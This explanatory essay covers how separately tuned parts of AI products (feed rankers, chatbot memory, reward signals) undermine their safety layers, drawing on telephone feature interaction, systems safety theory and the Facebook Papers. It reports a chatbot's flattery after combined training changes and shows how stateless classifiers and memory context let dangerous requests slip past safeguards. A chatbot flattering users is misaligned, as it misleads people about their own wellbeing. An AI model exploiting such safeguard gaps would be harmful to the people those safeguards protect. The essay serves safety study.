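# When separately optimized components of one AI product work against its safety layer

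## The parts of an AI product and how they are tuned apart

An AI product such as a chatbot or a social network's feed is made up of many components, including models, databases, filters and rules, though it looks like a single system to its users. Each component has its own goal, its own measure of success and usually its own team. Some pick out posts that a person is likely to enjoy, store a user's preferences or search the web. Others are meant to prevent harm, and these form the product's safety layer: refusals trained into a model, written safety instructions, automated filters, warnings and human reviewers.

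A component conflict occurs when one component, working as intended, makes the safety layer of the same product less effective. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked good alone seem to have combined to cause this. How such conflicts can arise depends on what the components are, the order in which they act and what information each one receives.

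### One post in a social feed

The feeds of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) share a basic design. The system gathers candidate posts, predicts how a given user will react to each, combines the predictions into a score and shows the posts with the highest scores first. Posts can also be removed or demoted during this process. A demotion lowers a post's score so that fewer people see it.

In a hypothetical case, a member of a town's Facebook group uploads a mocking photo of a neighbor, and an argument starts underneath it. The site uses a classifier, a model that scores content for one kind of harm so that a rule can act on the score. The classifier estimates a 60 percent chance that the photo breaks the site's bullying rule, but in this example the site removes such posts automatically only above 95 percent.

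When another member of the group opens the app, the system first collects what that person's friends, groups and Pages have posted since the last visit. This step leaves out posts already flagged for breaking the rules, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). At 60 percent, the photo was not flagged, so it stays in. It may also be shown to the same person again. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes a rule that brings back posts a user has already seen if they have since started an interesting conversation among the user's friends.

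More than a thousand candidate posts may be left. Meta next runs what it calls integrity processes, which determine which harm-detection measures apply to each post. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500 posts, and larger neural networks score those.

Meta says this ranking system has over 100 prediction models. Among other things, they estimate how likely the user is to comment, how many further replies that comment would draw, and whether the user would say in a survey that the post was worth their time. Meta also predicts whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution, and combines this prediction with all the others to produce the final order. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the strength of a demotion varies with the system's confidence and the poster's past violations. At this point, then, the safety layer receives information about what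 the mocking photo shows, whether fact-checkers have rated it false, and how many confirmed violations the account has. But its output is a number that enters the same calculation as the high number of comments predicted for this photo.

X places its main safety check later. In the code for its "For You" feed that X published in May 2026, a neural network predicts fifteen possible actions by the user, from liking and replying to muting and reporting. The score is their weighted sum:

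Score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted chance of a given action. Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and then runs a visibility filter, which removes content such as spam, violence and gore. The filter overrides even the highest score, but any post it misses keeps the rank the predictions gave it.

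In both published designs, the safety layer has little access to the feed as a whole. Facebook's main pass scores each post independently, and X deliberately keeps candidate posts from influencing one another's scores so that it can store and reuse the scores. Some later steps compare posts, such as X's penalty for repeated authors and Facebook's rule against several videos in a row, but their stated purpose is variety. Twenty posts about extreme dieting, each acceptable alone and by a different author, could pass both of these steps.

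### One message in a chatbot

Unlike a feed, which selects from what other people wrote, a chatbot generates its own output, so part of its safety layer sits inside the model.

In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with reward signals and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. A reward signal scores some quality of an answer, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it. The company's choice of signals and their relative weights shapes how the finished model behaves, including what it refuses.

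Suppose a user writes to a chatbot about wanting to hurt a former colleague. Three days later, in a separate conversation, the same user asks what time the office where the colleague works closes on Fridays.

The product places the user's question in a longer text that starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. These instructions can change the model's behavior considerably. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found that its September 2026 model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of such requests on claude.ai, the company's own chat site. Anthropic had largely dealt with a regression in the previous generation's replies about suicide and self-harm by updating the same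 prompt. A safety result for the model alone therefore can't be assumed to hold for the product, or vice versa.

Some of the text also comes from long-term memory, the facts about a user that an assistant stores and gives to the model in later conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mostly when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. In the 2026 version, a background process keeps an updated synthesis of many past chats, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it can shape the wording of web searches, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

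For the question about the office, memory might supply the user's city and former employer, and a search tool would then find the right branch and its hours. The safety layer can act on search too, though it should not affect a page of opening hours. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, ChatGPT's search selects results by factors such as relevance, recency and the user's intent, and it may leave out sites with, for example, instructions for violence.

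Classifiers score both the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic can run several at once, each for a specific kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a classifier flags something, the product can add instructions to the system prompt before the model answers or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. It can also send the query to a different model. In a published system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that a safeguard may have redirected the user's query to it from the model the user selected.

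The question about closing time would probably trigger none of these classifiers. Its wording isn't alarming, and a stateless classifier judges each message or conversation with no record of earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a remedy called the safety summary, a short factual note about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only for serious safety concerns. Together with further training, the summaries improved safe responses in internal tests spanning several conversations by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*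 (2026). By then, ChatGPT had been carrying facts from one conversation to the next for two years to personalize its responses.

Human reviewers come last. They can read the surrounding conversation and look at a user's behavior over time, so they see more than a stateless classifier can. But they start from what an automated system has flagged or somebody has reported, so they won't read the closing-time question unless one of those happens.

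### What it means to tune the parts apart

A component is separately optimized when a team adjusts it to improve its own metric and treats the rest of the product as fixed. For example, ChatGPT has two stores of information about the same user, personalization memory and safety summaries. OpenAI evaluates personalization memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. It evaluates safety summaries on safety relevance and factual accuracy. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy.

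OpenAI also tested whether safety summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. *Dreaming*, the announcement of the new memory system, includes no test of the reverse effect, whether richer personal memory changes replies in dangerous conversations. OpenAI may well have run one without publishing it.

Companies have good reasons to divide this work. Nobody could retune a feed with a hundred prediction models all at once, and detecting abuse takes different skills from ranking. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team, which includes specialists in policy, enforcement, threat intelligence and engineering, is separate from the fine-tuning teams that train Claude, though they work closely on what Claude should and should not do. An earlier release of X's recommendation code lists the network that ranks posts, the models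 that detect abusive content and the visibility filters as separate components. The filters alone are used for legal compliance, product quality, user trust and protecting revenue.

Components also tend to be tested separately. In 2025 OpenAI said it often tested many small training adjustments independently, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch. It checked the combined model with question sets for mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on sessions with experts, and safety evaluations. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, which left out much of what can go wrong when a user means no harm.

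The last check was a small A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behavior. An A/B test is useful because it tries the new part inside the working product. Its findings depend on what the company measures, and OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Rare harms are hard to catch this way even when somebody looks for them. Suppose that a harmful kind of reply appears in one conversation in 10,000, that a new version doubles the rate, and that each group in the test has 50,000 conversations. The expected counts are 5 for the old version and 10 for the new one. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would still split 15 cases at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. Somebody would also have to find those 15 conversations among 100,000. A product's makers can easily end up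 with weaker evidence for the safety of the whole product than for the safety of each part.

### What counts as a component conflict

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism with the mocking photo. In this example, the feed scores each post by adding the chance of a like to twice the chance of a comment, then halves the score if the post is probably bullying. The photo competes with a notice about a bake sale, which people often like but seldom comment on. The ranking team then finds that comments bring people back to the site more reliably than likes do. It raises the weight of a comment from 2 to 6, and return visits go up in its A/B test.

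| | Mocking photo | Bake sale |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Score with comment weight 2 | 0.45, halved to 0.225 | 0.28 |
| Score with comment weight 6 | 1.25, halved to 0.625 | 0.44 |

Before the change, the demotion put the photo below the bake sale. After it, the photo ranks above the bake sale, although the classifier still returns 60 percent and the demotion still halves the score. The teams responsible for the classifier and the demotion could rerun all their tests and find nothing wrong. This is a component conflict because the ranker does what its makers wanted, and restoring the old weight would restore the old order without any change to the classifier or the demotion.

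If a chatbot's memory correctly supplies the fact that the user is writing a crime novel, the model may treat a question about an office, and worse questions after it, as research for the plot.

The same photo can also reach the top of the feed without a component conflict. If the poster distorts the caption so that the classifier cannot read it, that is an outside attack, a deliberate attempt to defeat the safety layer. A component conflict requires no ill will. If the classifier learned from English examples and misses the same insult in Welsh, the classifier itself is weak and would miss the insult under any ranking formula. And if the company announces that it will no longer demote mockery of adults, it has deliberately and openly loosened its policy, and outsiders can dispute the decision.

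Meta openly made this kind of choice in July 2025, when it removed fourteen demotion guidelines, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. The removed guidelines included those for repeat violators, posts with suspicious virality and unsafe reporting about suicide.

An older entry in that log is harder to classify. In October 2023, Meta dropped its general guideline for content that comes close to breaking the rules because it had adopted a personalized approach, which makes such content less visible to people who prefer not to see it. Meta disclosed the change, so it counts as open policy. But each user's protection now depends on what the system predicts that user prefers, and Meta could weaken that protection by later adjusting the predictions, without adding an entry to the log.

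## Theory: why parts that pass their own tests can fail together

Telephone companies had conflicts between components long before ranked feeds existed. Once computers ran the exchanges, from the 1960s on, companies could add features such as call waiting and call forwarding to the basic service. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) describes how different developers usually added these features at different times and tested each one in isolation or with one particular service.

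Suppose a customer has call waiting and also a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. Each works on a line without the other. But when a second call comes in while she is on the phone, call waiting should play a tone and let her switch over, while forwarding should send the call to another number. The system can't do both with the same call, so one feature has to give way. According to 8x8's *Why Inbound calls do not follow forwarding rules*, call waiting takes priority on that company's business phones.

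That collision is a nuisance, but a collision matters more when one of the two features protects somebody. Calder and colleagues describe a caller whose phone has a screening feature that blocks outgoing calls to a listed number. The caller dials a friend whose number is not on the list. The friend's line is busy and forwards the call to the listed number, so the caller reaches the blocked number.

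*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives more examples from Zave's work at AT&T. Carol blocks all calls from Alice, but Bob forwards his phone to Carol's, and the forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's, so Carol's phone rings when Alice calls Bob. In another case, call blocking leaves an unwelcome call unanswered, which triggers voice mail, and the caller leaves an unwelcome message. A component of an AI product can likewise destroy information that another component needs, as forwarding did, or trigger another component that defeats its purpose, as blocking did.

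The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of features. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) looked at eight common telephone features, which make 28 pairs. Twenty of those pairs had specified interactions, with 37 interactions in total. A feed with a hundred prediction models has 4,950 pairs, not counting groups of three. Calder and colleagues conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing can keep up with this growth.

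Many interactions are harmless, though, and some are intended. Zave complains that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad. In her counterexample, two features could both handle a busy line, and a priority rule lets only the higher-priority one act, as the designers intended. A demotion in a social feed is an interaction of this kind, since it exists to change the effect of the ranking score. Showing that two components affect each other therefore does not by itself show a component conflict.

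### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can cause an accident even when every part meets its requirements. She distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its requirements specify, and a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. For example, a car can crash because the driver braked too late, even though the brakes worked as specified.

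Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded during descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. She calls this a component interaction accident, in contrast to a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

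This is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the lander sent back no data from its descent. One could also reasonably call the software a defective part. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but did not make the requirement specific.

The disagreement is partly about where to draw the boundaries between parts. Ladkin (1999) argues that the same event can be a component failure or an interaction failure, depending on how the analyst divides the system. An analyst who treats the legs, sensors and engine software as one landing system will call the event a component failure. In an AI product, the useful boundaries are usually those between teams, because they determine who tests what.

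The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Leveson's account of the accident is more about teams than machinery. The ship was not on its usual route, and the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach its upper car deck at high tide, so the crew filled the forward tanks to lower the bow. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep. The officer who normally checked them had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, and the captain had no indicator light to warn him they were open. Water came in and spread across the car deck, which the designers had built without dividers so that vehicles could drive on and off easily.

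A sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its bow doors open, so the open doors alone did not sink the *Herald*. This is a less clear example than the lander, because one man plainly did not do his job. But the people who designed the ship, chose the berth, set the timetable and managed the cargo each worked with the information they had, and none knew how their decisions would combine with the others'.

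Leveson also distinguishes an organization's mission from the constraints on it. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, but it must do so without poisoning its neighbors. Constraints can conflict with the mission and with one another. Train doors must stay shut between stations, yet they must open anywhere in an emergency. A chatbot has a similar problem with memory, since forgetting what users said protects their privacy but can hide a dangerous pattern.

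### Fair parts in an unfair system

Unlike case histories, an existence proof can rule out some general fixes. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved such a result about fairness in *Fairness Under Composition*. In their main definition, a classifier is fair if it treats similar people similarly, meaning that the difference between two people's chances of a given outcome is no larger than the distance between them on a task-specific measure of how different they are.

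Take two equally qualified job seekers, Ana and Ben, and some invented numbers. An employer bids to show each of them a job ad with probability 0.5, which is fair because they are equally qualified. A grocery delivery service bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2. This is fair too, because Ana buys far more groceries. The page has room for one ad, and the grocer outbids the employer whenever both want it. A person therefore sees the job ad only if the employer bids and the grocer does not:

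Chance of seeing the job ad = (1 − grocer's chance of bidding) × employer's chance of bidding

This comes to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for Ana and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for Ben. Ben is four times as likely to see the job, although an audit of either advertiser would find nothing wrong.

Changing the rule for settling competing bids does not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, there are classifiers that are each fair alone but unfair together under every such rule. To restore fairness, they propose choosing one advertiser at random first and running only that advertiser's classifier. If the choice is made with a fair coin, Ana and Ben each see the job ad with probability 0.25. However, Ana's ad slot then stays empty 35 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

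The theorem is about fairness, so it doesn't directly prove anything about harmful posts or dangerous advice, but the same mechanism applies. One component changes which cases reach another, or what happens to them afterwards, and testing the second component alone misses this. Dwork and Ilvento also found that unfair components can combine into a fair system, so a failed test of one part is no more conclusive than a passed one. For example, a mediocre classifier may be good enough if the feed rarely shows anyone the posts it misses.

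### Components that learn from one another

Components built with machine learning are even harder to keep separate, because they often learn from data that other components produce or influence. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, calls this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything." If one input to a model changes, the weight the model gives every other input may change too.

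They warn that improving a part can make the whole worse. Suppose filter A misses 10 percent of harmful messages, filter B misses 20 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 2 percent of harmful messages then get past both. Engineers now replace A with a version that misses just 5 percent, but B misses all of those messages too. The share that gets past both rises to 5 percent, even though filter A misses half as many messages as before on its own test.

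Correcting an error can do similar damage. Suppose a bullying classifier has always overestimated, giving a 60 percent probability to posts that are bullying only 30 percent of the time. The ranking team multiplies each post's score by one minus this probability, and has found by trial and error that the resulting demotion is about right. When the classifier team fixes the overestimate, the multiplier for these posts goes from 0.4 to 0.7, and their scores rise by 75 percent. Sculley and colleagues add that a team may not know who uses its output, in which case it can't warn them.

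They also describe hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. Their example is a web page where one system picks the products and another the reviews. A change to one system alters what people click, and those clicks alter the other. On a social network, the loop can run through the people who write posts. If a new ranking formula rewards angry posts, some people will write angrier ones, and the classifier will receive posts unlike any in its tests.

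### A ranker against a classifier

A small model shows how large the effect can be. Let p be the share of all posts that break the rules. A classifier removes a share r of these before anyone sees them, and it removes no innocent posts. The ranker gives each surviving violation w times as many views as a normal post. Prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating posts, is then:

Prevalence = p(1 − r)w / [p(1 − r)w + 1 − p]

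The top of the fraction counts the views of violating posts, and the bottom adds the views of all other posts. If 1 percent of posts break the rules and the classifier removes 90 percent of those, prevalence is 0.10 percent under a neutral ranker (w = 1). If the ranker gives the remaining violating posts five times the normal views, prevalence is 0.50 percent.

| Share of violations removed | Prevalence at w = 1 | Prevalence at w = 5 |
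|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50% | 2.46% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 98% | 0.02% | 0.10% |

These numbers are invented, but the relationship between them follows from the formula. The safety result depends only on the product (1 − r)w. A classifier that removes 90 percent of violations, paired with a ranker that boosts the rest fivefold, protects users no better than a classifier that removes 50 percent under a neutral ranker. To cancel the boost, the classifier team would have to raise its removal rate from 90 to 98 percent, eliminating four fifths of its remaining misses. The team would not see this need in its own test, where r is still 90 percent.

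A ranker could also lower prevalence. If it gave violating posts half the normal views, prevalence would fall to 0.05 percent with the same classifier. It therefore matters whether w is above or below 1 in practice, and the best-known statement on this comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook.

In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018), Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. He said Facebook's research had found this in almost every category of content, including revealing photos close to the limit on nudity and offensive posts that fell just short of the company's definition of hate speech. The pattern seemed to exist wherever Facebook set the limit, so a stricter rule would only move the point where engagement was highest. His remedy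 was to train systems to detect borderline posts and show them to fewer people the closer they came to the limit.

If this is right, a ranker that favors engagement will tend to favor what the classifier misses. A classifier removes the posts it is most confident break the rules. Those it misses are often ambiguous, such as an insult in the form of a joke, and resemble permitted posts near the line. A ranker that predicts comments will score them highly without any information about the rules. The training data may add to the effect, because posts removed early collect no comments, so the ranker learns about violating material mainly from the posts the classifier missed.

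Part of this argument is extrapolation, because Zuckerberg described how engagement changes as permitted content approaches the line, but not what happens beyond it. He gave no figures for the effect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) quotes his claim and gathers evidence from elsewhere. One meta-analysis found that each additional moral-emotional word made a Twitter message 12 percent more likely to be shared. Leaked Facebook analyses found that highly engaging posts about politics and health were low quality. But two studies found more low-quality content in chronological feeds than in feeds ranked by engagement. Low-quality content doesn't necessarily break the rules, but those two studies are a good reason not to assume that w is above 1 for every platform and every kind of harm.

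People can engage more with things they like less. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a mathematical model of how this can happen when a user's impulses conflict with their considered judgment. In the model, as a platform makes its content harder to put down, engagement and the user's benefit at first rise together. Past a certain point, engagement keeps rising while the benefit falls. Eventually the user leaves and engagement drops to zero. A ranking team could therefore find that its metric matches user satisfaction well, then keep relying on it after the two have diverged.

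In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would drop some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, change how it enforced its rules and end fact-checking in the United States (Hendrix, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, 2025). If the pattern of 2018 still holds, the posts that now draw the most engagement on those topics include some that Meta would have removed before the change.

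### Two reward signals that are harmless alone

In the feed, one component undid part of another's work. Two changes to a chatbot's training can also cause damage together even if each is harmless alone.

Suppose someone on the fifth day of a fast asks a chatbot whether to carry on. A candid answer advises them to stop and see a doctor, and a flattering one praises their willpower. The company trains its model with a main reward signal for accuracy and safety, and wants to add two more, perhaps based on users' ratings and how long they keep chatting. The numbers here are invented. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on each new one, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

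Each new signal has a weight of 0.2, and the main signal has the remaining weight. With one new signal, the candid answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. With both new signals, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Main and one new signal | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
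| Main and both new signals | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.08 |

A team that tests either new signal alone will see the candid answer score higher, and may report that the signal is safe. When the company combines the two signals, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes the model more likely to flatter.

In statistics, an interaction effect is the difference between a combined effect and the sum of the separate effects. Whether there is one here depends on what the company measures. If it records only which answer wins, there is an interaction, because neither signal changes the result alone but the two together reverse it. If it records the scores, there is no interaction, because each signal simply cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.14. The first test would already have shown the lead shrinking from 0.20 to 0.06, a warning that is lost when a test reports only pass or fail.

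The example simplifies real training in one important way by limiting the model to two answers. A real model might find a third, just as candid but kinder, that scores 0.8 on all three signals. That answer would tie with the candid one on the main signal alone, but it would beat both others once the company added one or both new signals. Adding signals that users' approval can influence therefore increases the reward for both flattery and tactful honesty. Which of them a model learns depends on what it tries during training and how well the signals distinguish them.

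### Three explanations for the same failure

Suppose an outside researcher finds that 0.50 percent of views on a platform go to violating posts, up from 0.10 percent a year before. The table for the feed shows two possible causes. Either the ranker began to boost violating posts that the classifier misses, or the classifier got much worse while the ranker stayed neutral. In either case, somebody at the company may have known what would happen and gone ahead for the sake of growth. These explanations lead to different predictions.

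| Explanation | Testing the safety component alone | Undoing the change to the other component | The company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between sound parts | It does as well as before | The harm falls back | Each team reports success, and nobody has estimated the joint effect |
| Weakness of the safety component alone | It misses the same cases | The harm hardly changes | Its own tests show the gap, or never covered those cases |
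| A knowing trade of safety for growth | Either result is possible | The harm falls back if the trade was made through that change | Warnings or estimates of the cost date from before the decision |

The test of the safety component has to use a fixed set of posts. Otherwise, if authors have adapted to a new ranker by writing more ambiguous posts, an unchanged classifier will catch a smaller share of what comes in and look weak, although the ranker caused the drop.

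Improving one component can also fix a problem that another caused. Raising the classifier's removal rate from 90 to 98 percent brings prevalence back to 0.10 percent even when the ranker caused the whole increase. A company that sees prevalence fall after this repair may wrongly conclude that the classifier was to blame. A better test of the cause is to undo each change separately, and then both together.

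Unlike the other two explanations, a knowing trade concerns what people knew, so it can occur together with either of them. If executives approved a ranking change after a warning about its effect on moderation, the result would be both an interaction and a knowing trade. They might also underfund a classifier because a better one would slow growth.

After November 2018, Facebook could hardly say that nobody there had thought of the conflict between engagement and borderline content, because its chief executive had published an essay about it. But knowing about the conflict is different from knowing how much a particular change to the ranker would raise the prevalence of bullying, for example. A company can also end up trading safety for growth without anyone choosing to. An engineer might skip a joint test to meet a launch date without having any opinion about safety and growth. *A powerful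 new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) lists production pressure, complacency and poor management of change among the systemic causes of accidents. These causes make design flaws and human errors possible. Analysts use STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to look for them before anything goes wrong.

### How often such conflicts happen

None of these theories establishes how often such failures happen. Dwork and Ilvento proved that fair classifiers can combine badly and suspect that this is common in practice, but an existence proof can't show how common. Griffeth counted pairs of telephone features with specified interactions, not calls that went wrong. Leveson writes that losses are increasing in systems whose parts all work as designed, and her examples are refineries, chemical plants and aircraft.

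*Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* noted that, after years of research on modeling and detecting feature interactions, too little was known about which kinds occur in real systems. For AI products, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that safety is a property of the whole deployed system, and that many fixes improve one part of it while weakening another. They describe their work as an organizing framework and say it does not estimate how common these failures are.

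For a single feed, the formula at least shows what to measure: how many posts break the rules, what share of them the classifier removes, and how many views the rest receive compared with ordinary posts. Different teams are usually responsible for the last two numbers. An outsider who samples the feed can estimate how much harm reaches users, but would need those two numbers from before and after a change to work out which component was responsible.

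## Company documents: feed ranking against moderation

Some of the before-and-after evidence that outsiders usually lack became public in 2021. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to the US financial regulator and Congress, and a group of news organizations obtained redacted copies. These Facebook Papers contain ranking weights, test results and arguments between staff.

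The documents are also a selection. Facebook objected that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company, as Ortutay reported in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (2021). Many of the documents give one employee's opinion. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably," then argued that ranking lets bad content travel farther, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. Such a document is good evidence of what someone at Facebook believed or measured at the time, but weaker evidence that the company agreed or that the finding still held after the next change to the feed.

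### The switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions," or MSI, especially between friends and family. Zuckerberg said that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting, and that he expected time on the site to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal memos that the company also made the change because it feared users would eventually leave altogether.

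According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. A comment qualified if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "you people are an absolute disgrace" would count. Facebook could then multiply the total points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

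Suppose a baby photo gets 100 likes and two long comments from the parents' friends, which count in full and total 160 points. A post accusing local teachers of brainwashing children gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments. It scores 410 points before the closeness multiplier, whether the comments defend the post or attack it. If everyone who responded belongs to the same group as the poster, the score drops to 205, which is still higher than the baby photo's. If they are all strangers, it drops to 123. The multiplier therefore restrained arguments among strangers much more than arguments within a town's Facebook group.

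Staff settled on the weights in little more than a month. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. A Facebook spokeswoman said the company ran three tests of the formula before launch. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out that the internal note on this work doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts.

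By the ranking team's measures, the change succeeded. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised daily users in tests from August 2018, and a later internal note called it "beneficial for most metrics." Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, but the note that Metz cites lists time spent looking at News Feeds among the gains. The two may refer to different periods or measures, a common difficulty when reporters have internal documents without the underlying data.

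Other staff were finding problems, and in surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares." According to a memo that November, posts linking to the online publisher BuzzFeed drew more clicks when their comments were more negative, and the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. However, one memo found that content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant ones, so the emphasis on friends had some of the intended benefit.

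People who post on Facebook also adapted to the new formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of it. This is the kind of feedback loop Sculley and colleagues warned about. But the figure is the party's own estimate, and parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their tone.

The launch itself is consistent with an interaction between components that were each sound. The ranker did what its makers wanted and the moderation tools had not changed, but they now had to handle different material that more people saw. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, in effect described separate optimization when he told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. He said the company had an integrity team (Facebook's term for those who work to limit harmful content)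 to track these down.

Facebook's decisions in 2020 look more like a deliberate tradeoff. Data scientists had identified a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other content. According to her memo about the meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

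The company had tested a fix and knew its benefit, but its chief executive made the fix conditional on the ranker's own metric. The memo is Stepanov's account, not a transcript. A related proposal was to demote posts that had traveled far from their original author. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company used that measure sparingly because it affects harmless speech as well as misinformation, which is a reasonable objection.

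### Points for anger

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that, starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each new emoji reaction, including "angry," as five likes. One employee warned that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to that of four likes. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. In April 2019 the company began demoting posts that drew disproportionate anger, though it is unclear where or how widely it did so. For a time, then, the same ranking system could raise a post's score for each angry reaction and also demote the post for drawing a disproportionate number of them.

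Staff proposed several times to lower the weight of the anger reaction alone. Facebook dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute in 2019, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types." In 2020 the company cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 times that of a like, and that September it cut the weight of anger to zero. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

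Facebook had in effect undone one component's change, and the harm fell, as we would expect if the components interacted. The evidence is weaker because Facebook made other changes at the same time. It raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to equal two likes and stopped counting single-character comments. Merrill and Oremus don't report whether its analysts isolated the effect of the change to anger's weight.

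The record gives less support to the idea that Facebook deliberately promoted anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of the Post's article, argued that Facebook had raised the weight of every new emoji and had not intended the harm. That seems right for 2017. It doesn't explain why Facebook kept the weight after the 2019 findings, but the reason on record is reluctance to rank emotions, and the eventual fix did not reduce activity.

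### Demotions without a ceiling on scores

The clearest technical conflict in the papers is between how Facebook scored posts and how it demoted them. When the system judged a post to be bad, Facebook could cut its score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, but Merrill and Oremus report that in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached as high as a billion. Halving a score that high would still leave it far above the average.

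If the average score is 300, an ordinary post that the classifier flags drops from 300 to 150 and lands below most of its competitors, as intended. An outlier with a score of a billion drops to 500 million, which is still more than a million times the average, so it stays at the top of the feed. Facebook would have to halve the original score 22 times to get it below 300.

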